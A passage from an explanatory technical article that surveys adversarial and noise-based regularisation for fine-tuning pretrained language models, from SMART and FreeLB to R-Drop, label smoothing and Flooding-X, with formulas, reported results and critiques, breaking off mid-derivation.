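Miyato and colleagues presented the method for text purely as a regulariser, a way to make fewer mistakes on ordinary texts. They wrote that it is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because the shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They ran no word-substitution attacks, so the error rates above don't measure robustness to them.

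Images are different because an attacker can add a small shift directly to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that a VAT-trained classifier made far fewer mistakes than an ordinary one on images with moderate virtual adversarial shifts. However, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks and defences, describes the perturbation as a way to make the trained model smooth, not to cause misclassification.

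Some researchers tried to relate the shifts to language. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) only lets an embedding move towards other words, so a person can read the shift as a tentative substitution. According to *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019), unrestricted shifts make it hard to explain why the training helps. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) still lists VAT among the defence methods, and its table of examples includes the 2016 text paper.

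## How was the idea adapted to pretrained language models?

When Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied VAT to text in 2016, they pretrained their networks on texts close to the task, such as film reviews. After 2018, most researchers started from a model such as BERT, already trained on a large general collection of text. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of one task. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) added VAT's penalty to fine-tuning. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

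### Why fine-tuning overfits

Fine-tuning BERT for classification means replacing its top layer with a new one that outputs the task's labels, then updating all the weights. The labelled dataset can be tiny for a model of this size. RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, has about 2,500 training pairs. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 110 million parameters, or about 44,000 per pair. Many settings of the weights fit all the training pairs, but some of these rely on accidental patterns in those pairs and fail on new ones.

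Jiang and colleagues also blame "aggressive" updates, which can erase what the model learned in pretraining. Earlier remedies, such as lowering the learning rate or freezing some layers, took a lot of tuning. SMART has one component for each problem. A smoothness penalty limits how sharply the output changes near a training text, and a proximal term keeps each updated model close to the previous ones.

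### The two formulas

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output distribution on the embeddings $x$ of a text, and $\ell$ for the ordinary loss. The objective with the smoothness penalty is

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i;\theta), y_i) + \lambda_s\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_s(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta), f(x_i;\theta))$$

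where $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised KL divergence, which adds up the divergences in both directions:

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$$

For small shifts, the symmetrised divergence is about twice the one-way divergence. With two labels, it equals the change in the probability multiplied by the change in the score. In the earlier logistic example, raising the score by 0.5 takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.868, so the penalty is $0.068 \times 0.5 \approx 0.034$. Lowering the score by 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.046, so the symmetrised penalty still depends on the direction of the shift. For tasks where the model predicts a number, $\ell_s$ is the squared difference between the two predictions.

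The subscript $\infty$ means no number in an embedding may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Miyato and colleagues instead limited the total length of the shift. Under SMART's limit, the worst small shift for a two-label model changes every number by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

The proximal term compares the new model's outputs with those of a reference model $\tilde\theta_t$:

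$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s(f(x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)), \qquad \tilde\theta_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

The reference is a moving average of the weights from earlier updates. This term uses unshifted embeddings, so it limits how much the predictions change from one update to the next.

### The training loop

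Jiang and colleagues use one ascent step per batch and one weight update per reference model, which gives this loop:

1. Take a batch of texts and add random noise with standard deviation $10^{-5}$ to their embeddings.
2. Compute $\ell_s$ between the outputs for the clean and the noisy embeddings, and backpropagate to the noisy embeddings.
3. Divide the gradient by its largest entry and move the embeddings along it with step size $10^{-3}$. Clip the result so that no number is more than $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ from its clean value.
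4. Add up the ordinary loss, the smoothness penalty at the shifted embeddings (weight $\lambda_s$ of 1, 3 or 5) and the proximal term (weight $\mu = 1$). Update the weights with the gradient of this sum.
5. Update the moving average, with $\beta = 0.99$ for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards.

As in VAT, the search needs the random noise in step 1 because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean embeddings. The update in step 3 is a hundred times larger than the radius, so almost any gradient entry above 2% of the largest one pushes the corresponding entry of the perturbation to its limit, and in practice the search mostly uses the gradient's signs.

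The moving average is needed for a similar reason. If the reference were the latest model, every update would start at the reference, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The proximal term would have no effect, apart from the noise that dropout adds. On a small dataset, the average also stays close to the pretrained weights. With 32 pairs per batch, six epochs on RTE take about 470 updates, after which the pretrained weights would still account for about 40% of the average.

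SMART's radius is very small. A change of $10^{-5}$ in each of the 768 numbers of a BERT-base embedding has a length of about 0.0003. The radius that worked well on IMDB in 2016, if spread evenly across the words, moved each one by about 0.32, roughly a thousand times as far. The comparison is only approximate because the embeddings had different scales, but SMART's penalty clearly acts on inputs very close to the original text.

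### Results and ablation

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They also ran an ablation, in which they removed one component at a time. The table shows their scores for BERT-base on the development sets, which are labelled examples kept out of training. MNLI asks the same kind of question as RTE but has 393,000 training pairs. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, SST-2 is sentiment classification, and MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. All scores are accuracies in per cent except on MRPC, where the numbers match the F1 scores in the main results. (F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds.)

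| Training method | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| SMART, both components | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Without the proximal term | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, the smoothness penalty alone gives 0.9 of the 1.1 points gained, while the proximal term alone gives 0.3. The gain on RTE is by far the largest, but either component alone gives almost all of it. The RTE result is therefore not evidence that smoothness in particular helps, since the proximal term, which never shifts an embedding, did nearly as well.

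The RTE development set has only 276 pairs, so 70.8% and 71.2% differ by a single pair, and the whole gain is about 21 pairs. An accuracy of about 71% on a set this small has a standard error of 2.7 points from the choice of pairs alone. The random seed, which sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the data, adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found sizable differences between runs that differed only in their seeds, especially on the smaller datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported a variance of 18.22 on RTE over five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, compared with a variance of 0.16 on QNLI. SMART's ablation gives one number per cell without a spread, so its small differences on RTE mean little.

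The overfitting explanation is also open to dispute. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) argues that some runs do so badly because optimisation problems make the gradients vanish, not because of small datasets or forgetting. It attributes the remaining differences between runs to how well models with the same training loss generalise. If the ordinary RTE score came from a run with such optimisation problems, anything that steadied training could have raised it. This would fit the ablation, where two different terms had nearly the same effect, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it.

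SMART also improved a larger model, RoBERTa-large (a version of BERT with 356 million parameters and more pretraining), from 86.6% to 92.0% on the RTE development set. On the test set of about 3,000 pairs, the model trained with SMART scored 87.9%, slightly below the 88.2% of an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models. An ensemble has an advantage over a single model, so the gain may still be real, but the development set result probably overstates it.

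Training on labelled data from related tasks improved accuracy on RTE more than SMART did. When BERT-base was first trained on several GLUE tasks together, it reached 79.1% on RTE without a smoothness penalty and 81.2% with SMART. SMART helped more on MNLI pairs where human annotators disagreed about the label. Jiang and colleagues also applied SMART to adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models.

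### ALUM moves the penalty into pretraining

Applying the smoothness penalty during fine-tuning means repeating the search for adversarial perturbations for every task. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty during pretraining instead, where a single run serves many tasks. The method, called ALUM, keeps the smoothness penalty from SMART, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

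In pretraining, the label $y$ is a hidden word and $f$ gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The label is partly arbitrary, because if the original text was "the film was great", "good" would have been fine too. A search based on the label would train the model to predict "great" at every nearby embedding, whereas the penalty only trains it to give the same mixture of "great", "good" and other words throughout. Liu and colleagues report that the label-free version worked better, especially with noisy labels, and they gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

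They also dropped the proximal term, because it can take a lot of training time, and trained the model normally for 500,000 updates before adding the smoothness penalty for another 500,000. They found that this schedule made the proximal term largely unnecessary.

After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 85.8% on MNLI with ALUM pretraining and 84.5% with standard pretraining. A fairer comparison is with a standard model trained for 1.6 million updates, which took roughly as long as ALUM pretraining. That model scored 85.0%, so extra training accounts for 0.5 of the 1.3 points. The remaining 0.8 points suggest that the benefit of smoother pretraining lasts even when fine-tuning omits the penalty.

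ALUM also improved a model that gained little from further ordinary pretraining. Another 100,000 ordinary updates raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number with ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

### DeBERTa perturbs normalised embeddings

The effect of a fixed radius depends on the length of the embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues normalised them in 2016. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *DeBERTa* that embedding lengths vary among words and models, and vary more in models with billions of parameters, which makes adversarial training less stable.

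*DeBERTa* introduces Scale-invariant Fine-Tuning (SiFT), which normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. SiFT is inspired by layer normalisation, which rescales each vector using the mean and variance of its own entries, but the paper gives no formula for SiFT.

DeBERTa is a BERT-like model that represents a word's content and position with separate vectors. SiFT improved the 1.5-billion-parameter version on all eight GLUE tasks, raising its average score from 91.17 to 91.93 and its RTE accuracy from 93.9% to 96.5%, a difference of about seven pairs. The researchers report that normalisation substantially improved the fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, but their table compares SiFT with fine-tuning that has no penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the normalisation rather than the penalty.

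The same model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder collection of tasks, and was the first single model to pass the human baseline of 89.8. Most of its score came from the new architecture and its size. The GLUE comparison suggests that SiFT added less than a point.

### FreeLB trains on every ascent step

Two other well-known methods from this period belong to embedding-space adversarial training, so their search uses the correct label.

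Ordinary adversarial training with several ascent steps is wasteful. At each step, backpropagation computes the gradient for the embeddings, and it could give the gradient for the model's weights at almost no extra cost. The usual method ignores the weights until the search is over and trains only on the final shift. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, keep the weight gradients from all $K$ steps and average them:

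$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a random start, and each later $\delta_t$ is one ascent step from the one before. After $K$ steps, FreeLB ("free large batch") updates the weights once with $g$. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, in which each text appears at $K$ different distances from its original embeddings.

An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every ascent step, so the next step used a shift computed for slightly older weights. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed during the search. Dropout causes a similar mismatch because it switches off different parts of the network on each pass, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps. Over five seeds with RoBERTa-large, the median RTE accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing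 dropout, and 88.1% with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. It also made the models smoother, although smoothness isn't part of its objective. Zhu and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss they could find near each correctly classified development example. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB.

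### TA-VAT keeps a shift for each token

FreeLB limits the shift only for the text as a whole. It also starts from fresh noise for every batch, even if a token (a word or word fragment with its own embedding) has already appeared in hundreds of texts. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, changed both the limit and the starting noise in a method they call token-aware virtual adversarial training (TA-VAT).

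TA-VAT stores one shift vector for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, its shift starts from the stored vector, and after the last ascent step the new shift replaces the old one. The method also keeps a second, ordinary shift for the whole text and adds the two together. At each step, token $i$'s own shift $\eta^i$ changes according to

$$\eta^i \leftarrow n^i\left(\eta^i + \alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\lVert g^i\rVert}\right), \qquad n^i = \frac{\lVert \eta^i\rVert}{\max_j \lVert\eta^j\rVert}$$

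where $g^i$ is the gradient of the loss on the correct label. A final projection keeps the total within the radius. Li and Qiu say that this lets tokens with larger gradients move further. In the formula, though, the factor $n^i$ depends on the size of the current shift. Suppose that two tokens have shifts of length 1 and 0.5, and that both take a step of length 1 in the direction they already point. Their new lengths are 2 and 0.75, so the smaller shift falls from 50% to 38% of the larger one. The rule tends to concentrate the change on a few tokens.

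On the RTE development set, BERT-base reached 74.0% with TA-VAT, 73.0% without the stored shifts, 72.5% without the token-level limits and 70.0% without either. Li and Qiu also added the stored shifts permanently to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. This raised the RTE score from 63.5% to 72.0%, while shifts learned on MRPC and CoLA raised it to 69.0% and 70.0% respectively. They conclude that the shifts contain information that is useful across tasks, but the gains could instead reflect an unusually low ordinary score.

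Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports exactly the same ordinary BERT-base scores as *SMART* and *TAVAT* on all eight GLUE tasks, so the three papers seem to share one baseline. On the larger RTE test set, ordinary BERT-base scores 66.4% and TA-VAT 71.0%, a gain of 4.6 points compared with 10.5 on the development set. TA-VAT's lead over FreeLB also falls, from 4.0 points on the development set to 0.9 on the test set.

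### Does it matter whether the search uses the label?

Pereira and colleagues compared both kinds of search on BERT-base. The average GLUE development score was 81.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 83.5 with FreeLB and 83.7 with VAT, which here means SMART's smoothness penalty without the proximal term. The 0.2-point difference between FreeLB and VAT is small, and the two methods also differ in their number of ascent steps and training objectives. VAT's scores on five of the eight tasks are identical to those in *SMART*, so the comparison is not fully independent of that earlier work.

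The paper's own method, TAT, combines the two approaches. It picks a wrong label, favouring the mistakes the model makes most often, and shifts the embeddings towards that label. It then applies the label-free penalty at the shifted embeddings. TAT averaged 84.2, which suggests that labels can help to choose a useful direction for the shift even if the penalty itself ignores them.

In *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels*, Lee, Kim and Seo (2022) deliberately corrupted the labels of several datasets and trained a small convolutional network on them. On TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, with a noise rate of 50%, accuracy was 61.5% with ordinary training, 77.5% with VAT and 85.5% with their variant, which shifts the vector just before the output layer instead of the word embeddings. This shows that the penalty limits the memorising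 of wrong labels, but they didn't test label-based adversarial training, so we can't tell whether it would do worse.

### Two meanings of "virtual"

The word "virtual" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Miyato and colleagues originally used it to mean that the search uses no label. *FreeLB* uses it for adversarial examples that exist only as embeddings and don't correspond to real text. Li and Qiu follow *FreeLB*'s usage and say that it differs slightly from the original. Their method has "virtual adversarial training" in its name, but both its search and its training loss need the correct label.

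| Method | What the search raises | What training lowers | Meaning of "virtual" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMART, ALUM | change in the output | ordinary loss plus change in the output | no label |
| TAT | probability of a chosen wrong label | ordinary loss plus change in the output | no label in the penalty |
| FreeLB, TA-VAT | loss on the correct label | loss on the correct label at shifted embeddings | no real text |

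SMART's smoothness penalty can use unlabelled texts, as VAT did in 2016, but TA-VAT needs labels. A result for TA-VAT is therefore not direct evidence about a label-free penalty such as VAT's, despite the similar names.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still used for fine-tuning. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) compares a new method with other defences, including FreeLB and TA-VAT.

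*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies adversarial training on embeddings to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a few weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. With little data and noisy texts, the gains were substantially larger than for full fine-tuning. Based only on the number of trainable parameters, one would expect smaller gains, because training fewer weights should lead to less overfitting.

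*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) also uses a KL penalty, in this case to fine-tune speech translation models. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's outputs for ordinary inputs and for mixtures that contain adversarial text. Raising its weight from 1 to 10 improved results on adversarial inputs, though the improvement levelled off after 8, and worsened results on the original test set. The larger weight also made the translation loss count for less, so the model learned less from the original examples. A similar imbalance may also have caused VAT's failure on Rotten Tomatoes.

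*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists VAT among the penalties that can make a language model less sensitive to changes in its input. According to the paper, these penalties usually require less computation than adversarial training but may be less effective against targeted attacks.

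## Can the search for a worst direction be dropped?

SMART uses at least one extra forward and backward pass per training step to find a harmful shift to the input. Several later methods skip this search. Some compare the model's outputs before and after a random change to the input. Others leave the input unchanged and only keep the model from becoming too confident.

### R3F: random noise on the embeddings

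Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, keep SMART's symmetrised KL penalty $\ell_s$ but shift the embeddings at random. Their method, R3F, minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\ell_s\big(f(x),\, f(x+z)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I) \ \text{ or } \ z \sim \mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

The R3F experiments on GLUE used $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ and weights $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5. SMART also limits each entry of its shift to $10^{-5}$, so the two methods' shifts have similar lengths and differ mainly in direction. Unlike SMART, R3F has no proximal term.

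R3F needs one extra forward pass. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes and estimate the compute for a training step at 3 units for ordinary fine-tuning, 4 for R3F and 6 for SMART with one ascent step. The figure for R3F looks too low, because the penalty depends on both outputs and gradients must flow back through both passes. Counting every pass gives about 6 units for R3F and 9 for SMART, so R3F still uses about two thirds as much compute as SMART.

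With RoBERTa-large, R3F roughly matched SMART. The best of ten R3F runs scored 91.1 on MNLI, 71.2 on CoLA and 97.0 on SST-2, compared with published SMART scores of 91.1, 70.6 and 96.9. R3F's median was higher than SMART's on MNLI (91.10 against 90.85) but lower on SST-2 (96.2 against 96.6), where ordinary fine-tuning reached 96.4.

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute R3F's gains to a reduction in "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning on one task destroys information that would help with others. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. On every task the best result came from R3F or from R4F, a variant that also limits how quickly the final layer's output can change with its input.

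### R-Drop: two passes with different dropout

Noise of $10^{-5}$ seems too weak to explain these gains. For a model with two labels, the average noise penalty is about $p(1-p)\,\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings. At $p = 0.8$, the penalty reaches 0.001 only if $g$ has a length of about 7,900. Shifting the embeddings by a length of 0.001 could then change the score by about 8, which is hardly plausible for a working classifier.

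Dropout is a more likely explanation. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 10%, and dropout normally switches off a different random set of units in each pass. If it did so here, it probably caused most of the disagreement that R3F penalises. Running R3F with $\sigma = 0$ would test this, but they report no such run.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, use dropout as the only source of change. They run each text through the model twice, which gives two output distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and minimise

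$$-\log P_1(y) - \log P_2(y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\Vert P_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\Vert P_1)\Big]$$

R-Drop raised the average GLUE development score from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for RoBERTa-large. On a news summarisation task, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, was 44.16 with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.38 with R3F and 44.51 with R-Drop. So leaving out the embedding noise did no harm there, which fits the idea that most of R3F's benefit comes from dropout.

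With the extra pass, a training step needs about as much computation as one with a doubled batch. Liang and colleagues therefore compared R-Drop with ordinary training on doubled batches, using German-to-English translation scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Ordinary training reached 34.64 BLEU, or 34.93 with doubled batches. Two passes without the KL term also reached 34.93, and the full method reached 37.25. A step took about 10 milliseconds with R-Drop and 9 with the doubled batch, so the gain comes from penalising disagreement rather than from the extra computation.

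R-Drop learns more slowly at first. With its batch halved to keep the compute per step similar, it was behind ordinary training after an hour (33.61 against 34.18 BLEU) and ahead after an hour and a half (34.91 against 34.54). Its weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning. BERT-base scored 84.48 on MNLI with $\alpha = 0.5$ but 82.27 with $\alpha = 1.5$, which is below the 83.8 of ordinary fine-tuning.

R-Drop trains a model to make similar predictions when different parts of the network are dropped. This is different from requiring similar predictions on neighbouring texts, and Liang and colleagues did not test R-Drop against attacks. *ROSE* (2022) tests another fine-tuning method on AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with adversarially altered texts. The paper found that R-Drop improved robustness on several tasks but could not compete with strong defences.

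### Noise stability in the hidden layers

Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, penalise changes inside the network. They first injected noise into BERT-large at one layer at a time, scaling it to 5% of the norm of that layer's output. The disturbance faded quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in the higher ones, and more accurate models were usually less disturbed in the top layers.

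Their method, layerwise noise stability regularisation (LNSR), adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x^b$ of layer $b$ and compares the outputs of that layer and all $L - b$ layers above it. Write $f^{b,r}$ for the part of the network from layer $b$ to layer $r$. The penalty is

$$\sum_{r=b}^{L} \lambda^{b,r}\,\big\lVert f^{b,r}(x^b+\varepsilon) - f^{b,r}(x^b)\big\rVert^2$$

In the main experiments, the noise enters at the first layer and every weight $\lambda^{b,r}$ is 1. Like R3F, LNSR needs one extra forward pass. For small noise, each squared difference averages $\sigma^2\lVert J\rVert^2$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of that layer's output with respect to $x^b$. LNSR therefore penalises steepness in every direction, while SMART penalises it only in the worst one.

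Hua and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 random seeds per method on four small datasets, including STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. The table gives mean development-set scores.

| Training method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.13 | 87.57 | 60.54 | 89.38 |
| Noise without the penalty | 70.62 | 87.95 | 60.18 | 89.34 |
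| SMART | 72.23 | 87.86 | 63.16 | 90.11 |
| LNSR | 73.31 | 88.50 | 63.35 | 90.23 |

Training on noisy inputs without the penalty hardly helped, so the gain comes from comparing the two passes. Judging by the spread over seeds, LNSR's lead over SMART is clear on MRPC (0.64 points, standard error 0.17), borderline on RTE (1.08 points, standard error 0.57), and could be chance on CoLA and STS-B. Hua and colleagues wrote their own version of SMART, which may not have been tuned as well as the original.

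LNSR seems to work by reducing overfitting. On RTE, it lowered training accuracy from 95.9% to 90.7% while raising development accuracy from 70.1% to 73.3%.

### How much does the direction matter?

Random shifts almost never do much harm. A 40-word text has about 30,700 numbers in its BERT-base embeddings. For a two-label model and a small shift, the change in the score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the shift and the gradient. For random directions in $D$ dimensions, this cosine is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.006 here. Only about 2 in $10^{18}$ random shifts change the score even 5% as much as the worst shift of the same length, too few for any training run to come across one.

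But a penalty can measure steepness without finding the steepest direction. For a two-label model, the earlier $1/D$ result means that a noise penalty with $D$ times the weight equals the worst-case penalty on average. When $D$ is large, the noise penalty's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2}$ times its average, whatever the exact value of $D$, so it is only moderately noisy.

In practice researchers use far smaller weights. R3F's largest weight on GLUE is 5, whereas this calculation gives about 30,000. The calculation also assumes small shifts. With larger shifts, the output may change abruptly in one particular direction, which random shifts would miss. Replacing a word moves its embedding a long way in a particular direction, so noise is a weaker substitute for the search when the aim is to resist attacks.

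The case for random noise is better when the aim is accuracy on new, unaltered texts, where R3F and LNSR did about as well as SMART with fewer passes. With the older LSTM models, though, random noise reduced errors on the IMDB reviews only about two fifths as much as VAT did.

None of these studies compared its method with SMART or VAT at equal compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues gave each method the same budget for tuning, and Hua and colleagues appear to have trained every method for the same three epochs. SMART therefore used more computation than R3F and LNSR in these comparisons, and equalising it probably wouldn't help SMART. But the R3F, LNSR and R-Drop papers measure performance on ordinary test data, not under word-substitution attacks, so they don't show whether noise is enough for defence.

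Noise can also be limited to more relevant directions. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, argue that noise in the full space may be inefficient because many of its directions have nothing to do with the data. They find an input's $k$ nearest neighbours, take the differences between the neighbours and the input, and make these differences perpendicular to each other. The noise is a random mixture of these $k$ directions, meant to imitate natural differences between training and test data, not attacks. On average, it has at least $1/k$ of the effect of the worst shift among such mixtures, compared with $1/D$ for noise in the full space. However, that shift may still be much milder than the worst one in the full space.

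### Virtual data augmentation: mixing plausible words

*Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021) takes its directions from real words. A masked language model, which predicts words from their context, gives every entry $v$ in the vocabulary a probability of replacing the original word. The method adds Gaussian noise to these probabilities, giving weights $q_v$, and replaces the word's embedding with a mixture of the vocabulary's embeddings $E_v$:

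$$\tilde e = \sum_v q_v E_v$$

Suppose that the weights for "good" are 0.7 for "good" itself, 0.2 for "great" and 0.1 for "fine". The new embedding then lies close to "good" but leans towards the other two. After doing this at every position, training minimises

$$\ell(f(e),y) + \lambda\,\ell_s\big(f(e), f(\tilde e)\big)$$

where $e$ and $\tilde e$ now stand for the embeddings of the whole text. Each step needs one run of the masked language model and one extra pass through the classifier, but no gradient search.

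A word that fits the context can still have the opposite meaning, such as "bad" in place of "good". The method reduces this risk by giving the language model the original word instead of hiding it. If an opposite still gets a high weight, the penalty trains the classifier to ignore a difference that matters.

Unlike the noise methods above, virtual data augmentation (VDA) has results from a word-substitution attack, BERT-Attack. The table gives accuracy under this attack for models based on BERT-base, measured on 300 sampled texts each for Yelp and IMDB and 1,000 for each of the other datasets. MR is a set of short film reviews.

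| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | FreeLB | SMART | VDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 32.7% | 30.1% | 40.3% | 45.0% |
| MR | 21.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 33.9% |
| Yelp | 48.7% | 40.0% | 43.7% | 53.3% |
| IMDB | 31.0% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 30.7% |
| QNLI | 34.2% | 36.3% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| MRPC | 16.3% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 20.6% |

VDA beat SMART on all six datasets, but the researchers lacked the computing power to include SMART's proximal term. VDA did not help ordinary BERT on IMDB. Its gain on Yelp is uncertain, since an accuracy near 50% on 300 texts has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

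The substitute words seem to matter more than the noise. On AG News, the full method and four variants, one of them without noise, all scored between 44.5% and 47.8% under attack, compared with 36.0% for ordinary BERT in that experiment. On MR, VDA raised accuracy under attack from 21.5% to 32.6%, while adding real adversarial examples to the training set raised it to 28.7%. Using both raised it to 38.6%.

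### Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves the input unchanged and alters the label. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the correct label. With $K$ labels, smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of that probability and spreads it evenly:

$$y^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k y^{\mathrm{LS}}_k \log p_k$. The adversarial variant gives the whole share $\alpha$ to the label to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability.

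Take three classes, with the first one correct and $\alpha = 0.45$. The smoothed label is $(0.70,\ 0.15,\ 0.15)$. Suppose that the model predicts $(0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01)$. Its ordinary loss is only 0.02, but its loss on the smoothed label is

$$-0.70\log 0.98 - 0.30\log 0.01 \approx 1.40$$

A prediction of $(0.70,\ 0.15,\ 0.15)$ would lower this to its minimum of about 0.82. To reach that minimum, the model has to reduce the gap between its top score and the others from about 4.6 to 1.5.

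If the third class is the least likely, the adversarial variant's label is $(0.55,\ 0,\ 0.45)$. As the model's prediction moves towards this label, the second class becomes the least likely and receives the 0.45 instead. The 0.45 keeps alternating between the two wrong classes, so the prediction should settle near $(0.55,\ 0.225,\ 0.225)$.

Neither variant directly enforces smoothness around an input, because the loss depends only on the output for the training text itself. A model could predict exactly $(0.70,\ 0.15,\ 0.15)$ for that text and a different label for a near-identical one without changing the loss. Lower confidence alone doesn't make a model robust either. Dividing all its scores by three lowers its confidence but keeps the order of the labels the same for every text, so the same altered texts fool it. Any gain in robustness has to come from a change in the boundaries between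 labels. The boundaries may change because the model no longer gains from making its scores ever larger.

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, tested both variants on up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. They measured attack success as a share of the texts the model had classified correctly. With $\alpha = 0.45$, ordinary label smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 88.3% to 77.5% on AG News and from 96.4% to 88.9% on SST-2, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On SNLI the rate fell only from 96.5% to 96.2%. The adversarial variant reduced the AG News rate about as much, to 77.7%. Smoothing needs no extra passes through the model, because even the adversarial variant uses probabilities the model has already computed.

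A smaller $\alpha$ of 0.1 gave most of the benefit on AG News (78.4%) but little on SST-2 (94.4%). Smoothing also made some models easier to attack, including ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. On SST-2, it raised the success rate against ALBERT from 60.2% to 65.0% for BAE, an attack that gets its substitutes from a masked language model.

The gains were larger against attacks that use the model's gradients. The success rate of one of these, SemAttack, fell from 86.4% to 54.1% on SST-2. Smoothing may have made the gradients less useful to the attacker without removing as many of the harmful rewrites.

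### Flooding-X: a floor under the training loss

Flooding keeps the training loss $J$ from falling below a chosen level $b$. It replaces the loss with

$$\tilde J(\theta) = |J(\theta) - b| + b$$

With $b = 0.1$, a loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, while a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above $b$, but once the loss falls below $b$, the gradient changes sign and training raises the loss again.

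Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, work out what happens when the two kinds of step alternate. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step down followed by one step up gives

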